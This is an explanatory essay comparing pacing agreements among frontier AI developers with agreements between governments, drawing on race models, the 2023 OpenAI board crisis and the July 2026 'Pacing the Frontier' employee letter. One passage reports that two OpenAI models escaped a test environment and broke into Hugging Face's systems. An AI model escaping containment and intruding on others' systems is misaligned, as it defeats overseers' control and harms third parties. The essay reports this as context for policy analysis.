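# Coordination among frontier AI developers compared with agreements between governments

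## What is being compared, and what makes an agreement between rivals hold?

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Frontier developers compete for customers, capital and researchers, and agreed limits on that competition could arise in two ways. In developer coordination, the companies agree among themselves on restraint or shared safety practices, with or without government help. In an intergovernmental agreement, states make the commitment, through anything from a joint statement to a binding treaty, and each state then has to make the companies on its territory comply.

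The most demanding proposal for either developers or governments is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the advance of AI capabilities without necessarily stopping it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, recount that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing in September 2026 so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. Support in principle does not settle who would have to agree with whom, or why any of them would keep to the agreement.

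Most of the leading developers are American: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. (Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London.) *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists the same five, together with the chip designer Nvidia, as signatories of a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. In China, the developers closest to the frontier include Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Several publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can run and alter. Together, the American and Chinese governments therefore have jurisdiction over nearly all the companies that matter at present, but neither has jurisdiction over all of them.

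### Forms of agreement, and three questions to ask of each

Some forms of coordination require companies to give up much more than others. Shared standards require the least. Examples include a common test for dangerous capabilities or a common outline for safety frameworks, which are a developer's published rules for which capabilities call for which safeguards. Exchanging information requires more, because a company that warns others about a security breach or an unexpected capability also reveals something about itself to competitors. Joint pacing requires the most, because each company has to give up speed, which is what it competes on.

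Like companies, states can make agreements that commit them to different degrees. Dialogues commit them to little, and may begin as unofficial talks between experts from rival countries, known as Track II dialogue. Declarations put a shared position on record. A treaty creates legal obligations and may provide for inspectors. Comparisons between company and government agreements often go wrong by setting a form of one that demands little against a form of the other that demands a lot. A few companies can settle on a testing standard in months, while a treaty on AI development would take years, but that difference is weak evidence of which side could more easily agree to slow down.

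How easily the parties reach an agreement, whether it lasts, and whom it binds are separate questions, and an agreement can do well on one and badly on another. Two companies might take a week to agree on a pace for AI development and keep to it for a decade, while every other developer remained free to go faster. A treaty might bind every developer in both countries but collapse in its second year. Whether an agreement lasts depends largely on defection and verification. Defection means breaking the agreement, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage over those who keep it. Verification is how the parties check that the others are keeping it.

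### The race as a repeated game

The prisoner's dilemma, a game for two players, shows the difficulty that companies and states share. In each round, a player either holds back or races. If both hold back, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 1. If only one races, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Racing scores higher in that round whatever the rival does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so players who meet only once both race and score 1 each when they could have scored 3.

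Repetition changes the sums. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, stand for the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one; a patient player has a d close to 1. The two agree to restrain themselves, and each threatens to race for good if it catches the other racing. Cheating comes to light after k rounds. A player that keeps the agreement earns 3 in every round, a stream worth 3/(1 − d) today. A cheat earns 5 in each of the k rounds before discovery and 1 in every round afterwards, which is worth (5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, that is, when

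d^k ≥ 0.5.

If cheating is detected after one round, a d of 0.5 is enough to deter even a rather impatient player. If it stays hidden for four rounds, d must be at least about 0.84. Slow detection weakens an agreement in the same way impatience does, so a party that cannot make its rival more patient may still be able to strengthen the agreement by monitoring the rival more closely.

If there is also a 20 percent chance after every round that the contest ends for good, a d of 0.9 falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, because a future round counts only if it takes place. With d at 0.9, the player keeps an agreement even if cheating takes six rounds to discover, since 0.9^6 is about 0.53, which is above the threshold of 0.5. With d at 0.72, the player only just keeps it when discovery takes two rounds (0.72^2 is about 0.52) and clearly cheats when it takes four (0.72^4 is about 0.27). A larger prize also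 makes the agreement harder to sustain. If the lone racer earns 9 instead of 5, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the player with a d of 0.72 cheats even if discovery takes only one round.

An agreement is hardest to sustain when everyone knows which round will be the last. In that round, neither side has future cooperation to lose, so both race. Since both will race in the last round whatever happens, the threat of retaliation can't deter racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

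The same calculation applies to companies and governments, but the inputs differ: how long cheating stays hidden, how much the parties care about later rounds, how much a party gains by racing while the others hold back, and whether the injured side can respond.

### When the contest ends with a winner

In the discussion so far, the contest simply stops, but a race in AI might end with one side holding a lasting lead. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, an American research organisation, includes that prize in its model. Two countries race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thought in most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Each chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace, and exactly one reaches AGI first. The first country receives a payoff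 of A and the second receives B. If only one accelerates, the other still wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents catastrophe or serious instability.

Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain exceeds the shared cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, mutual caution becomes stable, because neither country gains by accelerating alone. For example, with A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.25, the gain is 20, so the countries face the dilemma when c is 15 but not when it is 30.

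Removing the dilemma does not guarantee restraint, because mutual acceleration is also stable. The model assumes that one accelerating country is enough to impose the full cost c on both, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate avoids none of that cost by holding back. The outcome therefore depends on what each country believes about the other, which is why Abraham and colleagues put great weight on verification. They also acknowledge that the game would change if two racing countries created more risk than one. Holding back would then have some value even against a rival that raced.

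They then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, so the returns from ordinary progress in the meantime also matter. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the threat of permanent acceleration can sustain caution, provided that mutual caution earns more per round than mutual acceleration. That condition is doubtful for commercial developers, since faster progress generally brings in more revenue. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) instead assumes that two companies earn 2 each per round if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. This is a dilemma only because unsafe development also carries an accumulating risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two safe companies expect 59 each, while two unsafe ones expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so mutual safety is better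 for them only if constant unsafe development carries a risk of disaster above about 13 percent. Companies in such a race have no reason to negotiate unless they believe in the danger.

A blog post, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), takes the pessimistic argument furthest. Overfishing and climate change allow many rounds, and the damage becomes visible to everyone, so cooperation eventually starts to look worthwhile. A race to AGI may have only one round, in which the first to arrive locks in its lead. Defection can stay hidden inside a data centre, and the loser may have no equivalent of a nuclear second strike with which to punish the winner. If all of that is right, the threat of punishment cannot sustain cooperation as it does in a repeated game. The post also gives the best reply to its own argument, which is that winning is worthwhile only if the winner can control what it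 has built, and racing makes that less likely. A developer or government that came to believe this would be less tempted to race alone, and perhaps not tempted at all. Models of bargaining cannot settle whether it is true, because that is a technical question, and the parties may answer it differently.

### What the parties can see

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking companies could limit their own development speed without government involvement. In their model, each company chooses its speed at every moment, from zero to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction, g, of full speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable company stays within what that knowledge can handle. If it goes further, both companies face a shared risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

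Whether two companies can sustain joint restraint depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a company's own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. If both slow down to the safe pace, a fraction g of full speed, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − g)α. If the hazard rate of racing is below the first figure, joint restraint cannot last. If it is above the second, racing regardless of what the rival does is no longer a stable choice, and companies can sustain the safe pace without threats. In between, either outcome can persist. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, this middle range runs from a hazard rate of 0.5 to 1. Two companies in that range would both prefer joint restraint but can still end up racing, because neither gains by slowing down first.

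Observation matters most in the middle range. If internal models stay hidden until release, a company can race unseen and build a lead that its rival cannot undo by responding later. Pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough, which is another form of the limit on k in the simple game. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the delay could be shortened by embedded evaluators, independent assessors with access to a developer's models and practices similar to an employee's. They add that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. However, the companies in their model agree on where the safe line lies, and real companies may not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even actors trying to behave responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. It also predicts that racing will increase secrecy and make American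 and Chinese cooperation on safety research harder, so a late agreement would start with worse information than an early one.

The oldest formal model of an AI race appears to support the opposite conclusion. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that danger tends to be greater the more competing teams know about capabilities, including their own. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and μ, and each team picks the safety level between 0 and 1 that serves it best given what the others pick. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety level. The model also includes a measure of enmity, e. At 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

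The table puts numbers into their formulas to show how large the effects are. It sets μ at 1, which means that a team that drops every precaution gains as much in the race as it would by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

| Probability of disaster | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
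| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team knows all of them | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, the safest case is the one where teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' positions. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, while one that knows nothing has to weigh the average case. When enmity is low, full openness is safer than each team knowing only its own position.

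This conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh less than it seems to. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, with no agreement and no later round in which to respond to a breach, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. Companies under a pacing agreement use information to decide whether to keep complying. Together, the two results suggest that verification should show whether a party is keeping its promise while revealing as little as possible about how strong it is. Those two things may be hard to separate when checking a developer's use of compute (the processing power, mostly specialised chips, that trains and runs AI models).

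### Two states or many companies

The older literature on AI races contains a simple objection to relying on developers, which is that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma becomes harder to sustain as players join. A race between the United States and China has two parties, who can watch each other, bargain and retaliate, while a race among private companies has many. One careless or desperate participant can undo the restraint of all the rest. If each party keeps its word with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others, an agreement between two holds with a probability of about 90 percent and an agreement among six with a probability of about 74 percent. Retaliation is also harder to target in a group, since a company that resumes racing to punish a cheat also hurts those that kept their word.

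The formal models mostly support the premise. In every row of the table above, the probability of disaster is higher with five teams than with two. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, the probability falls slightly, from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

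Gan reaches a similar conclusion with a model that gives each company its own supply of compute and lets it choose how much to spend on capability research. Two competing companies spend 11 percent, three spend 50 percent, and four spend 95 percent, the most the model allows. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two companies to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the intensity of competition until three companies spent 50 percent. Gan also assumes that, at any given level of spending, adding companies does not change the industry's total hazard. If each new company adds its own hazard instead, companies may respond by spending less on research, but total risk still rises in every case Gan computed, from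 one company to five.

In the same model, the number of companies matters less than the objection supposes, and less than whether they all obey a common rule. Going from three companies to two lowers the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. A rule that holds all three to the level of research that is best for them as a group lowers it by 69 points, from 75 percent to about 6 percent, and stretches the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69 months. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the rule still lowers it to about 4 percent. Gan doubts that a voluntary pledge could serve as such a rule, since each company would gain by speeding up again. But that conclusion depends on the simplifying assumption that companies set their research spending once and never respond to what the others do. The model therefore leaves out the threat of retaliation, which sustains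 pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Treating two states as two players also leaves out the companies and agencies within each one. Abraham and colleagues assume that each country steers its own companies, and they leave games with more than two players, including private companies, to later work. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper on a 2018 strategy meeting, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues caution against treating China as a single closed entity with one AI programme. Many agencies and interests are involved there, as they plainly are in the United States. Under a treaty between the two governments, every developer would still exist and still have its reasons to race. The problem of many parties would arise when enforcing the treaty at home instead of when negotiating it, but a government has powers over companies that the companies lack over one another. The objection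 is therefore a stronger argument for involving governments in an agreement than for limiting the agreement to two parties.

The number of competitors may also matter less when they trust each other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, enmity matters as much as the number of teams, and five teams can be safer than two if they care less about who wins. When every team knows every team's capability, five teams at an enmity of 0.5 are about as safe as two teams at an enmity of 1, and five teams at lower enmity are safer. Researchers at competing laboratories may form what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect in their field and can influence policy. Whether their personal ties make developers more willing to cooperate is an empirical question. Duettmann and colleagues recommend building a trusted group of experts and decision-makers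 who could coordinate quickly in a crisis, and starting with concrete problems where little is at stake. Starting with low stakes is sensible in a repeated game, because each side can learn how the other behaves before a breach could be ruinous.

### Features for comparison

Seven features of an agreement largely determine how it fares in these models, and companies and states differ on all of them. The number of parties affects how long bargaining takes and how many chances there are to defect. Trust is what each party expects the others to do when nobody is watching. It matters most when restraint and racing are both stable outcomes and the parties' expectations determine which one occurs. Communication lets the parties settle on the same outcome and clear up an apparent breach before they retaliate. None of these three features gives a party a reason to keep a promise that has become burdensome.

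Whether an agreement holds depends more on observability and the power to punish. Observability determines k, the time a breach stays hidden in the repeated game. If k is short, an agreement can hold even between fairly impatient parties. Punishment must be painful and still possible once the breach is discovered. Companies can resume racing or withhold cooperation and information, and states can also impose sanctions and export controls. If the cheat already has a decisive lead, any of these may come too late. The two routes also differ sharply in legal authority, the power to compel. A government can fine or close a company on its territory, but no higher court can do the same to a rival government. Companies can sign contracts with one another, though competition law may forbid the terms that pacing requires.

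The last feature is coverage, the share of capable developers that an agreement binds. It conflicts with the first, since each extra signatory improves coverage but makes the agreement harder to reach and keep. Partial coverage can reduce risk less than hoped. In Gan's three-company model, when only one company cuts its research to the level that is best for all three jointly, its rivals slow down only from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the cut achieves about 27 percent of the risk reduction that the same limit would bring if it bound all three.

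## Do shared networks, location and employment make developers readier to cooperate?

If developers can reach an agreement more easily than governments, the reason is probably trust and communication. Many leaders of the top American developers once worked together, most of these companies have offices in the same part of California, and staff move between them. Officials in Washington and Beijing have no comparable ties. But people who know each other well can still compete hard, so these ties alone are not evidence of restraint.

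### The argument that a pause should be easy

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, makes the optimistic case in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026). She writes that four chief executives, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk, all say AI is a huge danger to humanity but keep building it, supposedly because competition leaves them no choice. She asks what exactly prevents them from agreeing to pause, since they are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them was a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game in which players form alliances that the rules do not enforce.

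Her essay is a few paragraphs long and consists mostly of questions, but the argument behind it has five premises:

1. The four believe the danger is great enough that a joint pause would be better for each of them than a race.
2. They can talk to one another and bargain competently.
3. Each can win over the other people whose cooperation a pause requires.
4. Together they can work out how to check and police the pause.
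5. China's leader, whose cooperation is also necessary, responds to incentives, and they can reach him.

An earlier essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), similarly suggested that persuading the ten most relevant laboratory leaders to take the danger seriously would be enough for a decent slowdown, though Grace said she had little evidence for this. She also argued that coordination often needs no agreement at all. For example, almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody wants to. If advanced AI is bad even for the person who builds it, accurate information could achieve much of what people expect from a treaty.

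Grace illustrates the point with a game in which two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. With weapons, this is the prisoner's dilemma, and both build. For AI, Grace adds a chance, p, that building by one or both players leads to a disaster, which costs each player 10 and prevents any transfer between them. If the rival holds back, a player expects 9 − 20p from building and 0 from holding back. If the rival builds, the player expects −1 − 10p from building and −10 from holding back.

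Whatever the rival does, building is the better choice if p is below 45 percent and the worse one if p is above 90 percent. In between, each player does best by doing what the other does, and a frank conversation might be enough for them to settle on restraint. Grace's example, with p at 50 percent, falls in this middle range. She stresses that the numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If the loss from a disaster is 100 units instead of 10, the lower threshold drops from 45 percent to about 8 percent.

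Personal ties are therefore most useful to people who already hold similar views about the danger. Suppose that a disaster would mean a loss of 10 units, and that one executive puts its probability at 30 percent and another at 60 percent. The more worried executive would hold back if the other did, but the less worried one gains by building whatever the other does. Knowing this, the more worried one builds too. Being old friends would not help them, except perhaps by giving them a chance to change each other's minds.

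### Do the leaders believe it, and are they free to act?

There is some evidence that AI researchers and company leaders share a belief that AI could be catastrophic. Grace reported in Time in 2023 that nearly half of the more than 550 AI researchers she had surveyed saw at least a 10 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. That May, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In Grace's game, whether a 10 percent risk is a reason to hold back depends on how much worse extinction would be than losing. Grace also pointed out that researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care much more than the public does about which company wins. If so, it would take a greater risk to deter them.

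Readers who commented on the 2026 essay doubted that the four executives could act on their beliefs. One argued that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have borrowed their power rather than owning it, and may keep it only while their companies make progress in AI. Musk owns more of what he runs, but he still depends on investors who expect growth. By this reasoning, Xi Jinping might find it easier to stop than any of the four, because his position depends least on AI. Another reader said that chief executives have less control over their companies than they like people to think.

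Critics also questioned the sincerity of the warnings. Investors who hear a founder say his product could destroy the world may conclude only that it is powerful, so alarm can be good for business. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that developers generally think stopping is impossible, which he considers a mistake, and that they expect somebody else to build the technology if they don't. He added that many want to make a great deal of money and that some would welcome the replacement of humanity by AI. Better communication could correct a false belief that rivals will never stop, but it would not change the minds of developers who want the money or would welcome humanity's replacement.

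Even sincere leaders may prefer to race. One commenter imagined two companies that could each settle for half of the world's resources, but might instead choose a race that gives each a 49 percent chance of taking everything and carries a 2 percent risk of destroying the world. If losing is worth nothing to them, the race is attractive only to a leader who values everything more than 2.04 times as much as half (1/0.49), or who overrates his chance of winning. The same commenter described a more troubling case, in which a company's leaders are nearly certain that a particular rival would build a superintelligence with goals its makers did not intend. They would feel obliged to beat the rival even if their own attempt had a 50 percent chance of going equally wrong. Concern about safety is then a motive for racing, and close acquaintance could strengthen that motive, since people often have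 firm opinions about the character of former colleagues.

Another reader thought that, without a broad popular movement against AI, only fear among the powerful would bring about a pause. Events in July 2026 partly fit that view, because fear at least changed what a chief executive was prepared to say in public. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported Altman's remark that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to adapt.

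### Former colleagues

Three of Grace's four executives have ties to OpenAI. Altman and Musk helped to found it in 2015, and Amodei led research there before leaving to start Anthropic with colleagues in 2021. The fourth, Hassabis, co-founded DeepMind, and Musk was an early investor in it before Google bought it in 2014. Before OpenAI, Amodei worked at Google and at the Californian laboratory of Baidu, a Chinese technology company.

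The developers have more connections below the level of chief executive. John Schulman, another founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and became chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a newer laboratory, in 2025. Shengjia Zhao left OpenAI in 2025 and is now chief scientist of Meta's AI division. Jan Leike has worked on safety at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in turn. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that analyses employment records, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. The ratio for DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly eleven to one. Anthropic therefore has many more people who know its rivals from the inside than its rivals have who know Anthropic.

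Such careers make it easier for developers to talk. Former colleagues share a technical vocabulary, know whom to call when something goes wrong, and can judge whether an alarming claim from another laboratory is serious. None of this obliges anyone to keep a promise, and some of these people have quarrelled badly. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI after disagreements about its direction. One of Grace's commenters observed that Musk has already tried making a deal with Altman. In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they had abandoned the non-profit mission the founders had agreed on. OpenAI rejects the claim. Whoever is right, the dispute is over an alleged broken promise among people who knew each other well, had started an organisation together and had professed the same worry about AI.

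Past dealings can build trust, as they do in a repeated game. But the best-known venture among the four left at least one of them distrustful, and any pacing agreement would be weaker without the developer he controls.

### A shared region and labour market

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Google is in Mountain View, Meta is in Menlo Park, and xAI has had its main offices in Palo Alto, all within about 65 kilometres to the south. London, the home of Google DeepMind, is the other large Western centre, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also employ researchers there. ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI are in Beijing, while Alibaba and DeepSeek are in Hangzhou, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The leading American developers could easily meet in person, but including the Chinese developers would require visas and, in practice, the tolerance of two governments.

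California law does not enforce most contracts that forbid an employee to join a competitor, which makes the local ties even closer. When researchers change jobs, they take what they have learned with them, even if they copy no files. This can speed up the race, since a method that one laboratory developed at great expense may reach another within months. Such moves also create ill feeling. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's employees to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied.

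The effect of leaks on an agreement is harder to judge. If ideas spread quickly, a company gains less by secretly breaking a pacing agreement, because it will not keep its lead for long. Secret work is also harder to hide when people have friends at other companies. But Armstrong and colleagues found that a team with no agreement to protect takes more risks when it knows that a rival is close behind, and gossip provides that knowledge. So proximity might help to preserve an existing agreement but make the race more dangerous when there is none.

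Evidence that location makes companies cooperate is thin. In July 2026, staff from rival companies signed a joint letter about the pace of AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that xAI was the only conspicuous absentee. Its researchers work in the same towns as those of the other companies. The share of staff who signed was about five times as high at Anthropic as at Google DeepMind. DeepMind's staff are spread between London and California, which may account for some of the gap, but location cannot explain why Anthropic's rate was three times OpenAI's, since both are based in the same city. The employer seems to matter much more than location, whether because each company attracts people of a certain outlook or because some make it safer to speak.

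### What employees have done together

The most forceful collective action by AI developers' staff so far took place inside one company, OpenAI. On 17 November 2023, its board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened in a signed letter to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. He returned as chief executive less than a week after his dismissal, with a largely new board.

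The revolt supports part of Grace's case, because it showed that employees who act together can overrule the people who formally govern a frontier developer. A workforce that wanted a pause would therefore have leverage. But the revolt weakens another part of the case, because these employees used their leverage to restore a chief executive, against a board whose job under a non-profit charter was to guard the company's mission. They also had money at stake, since the crisis threatened a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Staff who own shares have a reason to resist anything that lets a competitor pull ahead. They should mind a joint slowdown less than a unilateral one because, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company gives up less growth when its rival slows down too.

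Employees have since begun to act across company lines. In early 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter on the military use of AI, after Anthropic had turned down an arrangement with the US Department of War that the other two companies were reportedly negotiating to accept. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI* reports that the signatories accused officials of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that a competitor would give in. The tactic works only if nobody knows where the others stand, so the signatories set out to make their position known. This was a modest use of ties between rivals, but knowing the other player's intentions can decide the outcome in the middle range of Grace's game, where each player does best by copying the other.

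The much larger letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

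akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatory list made on the day of its release, recorded 1,134 names, of which 267 were anonymous. The total later rose to at least 1,324, the figure given by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. The table combines the launch list with estimates of each company's participation that Mowshowitz reproduced. Those estimates use slightly later counts of signatures and take staff numbers from the networking site LinkedIn, so they are rough.

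| Employer | Signatories at launch | Share of all signatories | Share of the employer's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | no estimate |
| All others | 18 | 2% | no estimate |

The remaining 18 included people at Thinking Machines, Microsoft, Amazon and several small laboratories. Almost everyone worked for an American company. One exception was an anonymous employee of Mistral, a French developer, and no Chinese developer appears on the list. The list gives signatories' employers but not their countries, so it does not show how many live in London or hold foreign passports.

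The seniority of some signatories partly made up for their limited number. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, who found such agreement striking in an industry full of bitter rivalries. Anthropic and OpenAI, as companies, endorsed the letter or its aim. Gold reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

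Yet the letter exerted far less pressure than the OpenAI revolt of 2023, when over 90 percent of the company's staff threatened to leave. In 2026, about 3 percent of OpenAI's much larger staff signed a request, with no threat attached. The number of signatories also fell, from more than 700 to 330 at launch. The letter still needed outside help from two non-profit organisations, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, which helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

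### What the signatories agreed on

Careful wording allowed people with very different opinions to sign the text. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote in a comment on his signature that an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, might soon be urgent. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to one improvised in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doubted that automated research was the right target, or the only one. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile, because a more explicit text would have attracted fewer important signatories.

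Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, was less satisfied. In a critique that Mowshowitz reprints, he complains that the letter avoids stating how great the danger is, although experts' estimates of the chance that AI destroys civilisation range from 2–20 percent to above 90 percent. In Grace's game with equal losses, someone at the bottom of that range would always build and someone at the top never would. These researchers are therefore not an epistemic community on the size of the risk. They do agree that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone, and that may be more useful for reaching an agreement than a shared estimate of the risk.

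Friendships between developers provide neither verification nor common rules, and most of the comments on who should lead suggest that personal ties are not enough. The people best placed to arrange a pause privately chose to ask Washington for help instead. Hadfield wrote that frontier laboratories currently cannot coordinate effectively, and Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wrote that the risks are too serious to be left to voluntary commitments. Experts told Nolan that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the laboratories want a neutral body, with government backing, that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time.

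There were dissenting voices. Schulman hoped that laboratories would start to design the mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government became involved. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought that coordination among American laboratories was feasible and possibly straightforward, and that the larger threat came from competition with China. Their view fits Grace's better than the letter itself does. It also suggests a more limited version of her claim, in which the four executives could reach an understanding among themselves but would find it hard to keep while a capable outsider remained free to race. (Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026, and the replies of the other three, came after all of these comments.)

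Developers whose staff had agreed in the letter on the need for tools could still disagree on other policies, such as open-weight release. Shortly before the letter appeared, many technology companies had signed a statement in favour of open-weight models. Willison points out that Anthropic did not sign it, and that Amodei then published his own position, which stressed the danger of authoritarian governments building more powerful models than America's. Open-weight release is one of the main things that an agreement on pacing would have to control, because a company cannot slow down the use of a model once it has published it.

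### Ties between American and Chinese researchers

The ties among American laboratories also extend to China, though they are strongest between individual researchers and weakest between companies. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied authors at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth of researchers working at US institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Zhao, the Meta scientist near the top of the July letter, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing before he went to Stanford. Many people in American laboratories can therefore talk to Chinese researchers in Chinese and may have old classmates at Chinese companies.

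American and Chinese researchers collaborated on about four times as many AI papers in 2021 as in 2010, according to Stanford University's AI Index, and on more than researchers from any other pair of countries. But the number rose by only about 2 percent in 2021. The figures also cover only published research, most of it from universities, so they are weak evidence about contact between the teams that train frontier models, which publish much less of their work.

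Those teams may have fewer foreign ties than the conference figures suggest. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. If China's leading developers increasingly train and recruit their staff at home, Chinese and American researchers will lack the shared background that helps Anthropic's researchers talk to OpenAI's, even though it would be most valuable between them.

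The US and Chinese governments have both made contact between their countries' researchers harder. Since 2020 the United States has refused student and exchange visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers it links to institutions that support China's military. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Such measures give researchers a personal reason to avoid even harmless conversations with counterparts abroad. American developers don't face these obstacles when they talk to one another, although competition law limits what they may agree to.

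Grace thinks people exaggerate the distance between researchers in Asia and America. In her 2022 essay, she says she wrote to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia. Perhaps a hundred replied, and she found it much like corresponding with Americans. The replies show that those researchers were willing to talk, but not whether their employers or governments would accept a limit. Grace also argues that China is in a strong position to propose a mutual slowdown because the United States fears being overtaken. Some of the July signatories shared her hope. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination would become possible once people in both countries, and in all the laboratories, could see that the others also wanted to slow down. People could not learn this from the letter alone, because nobody from a Chinese developer had signed it.

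### From talking to keeping a promise

Employment ties could make promises more credible in two ways. Staff can notice a breach, because a large training run involves many people, some of whom have friends at the companies the breach would harm. They can also punish a breach by leaving, and the OpenAI revolt showed how quickly the threat of a mass departure can work. Both depend on employees learning of a breach and objecting strongly enough to risk their jobs and, in many cases, valuable shares. A company that intended to cheat could tell only a small, loyal team about the project.

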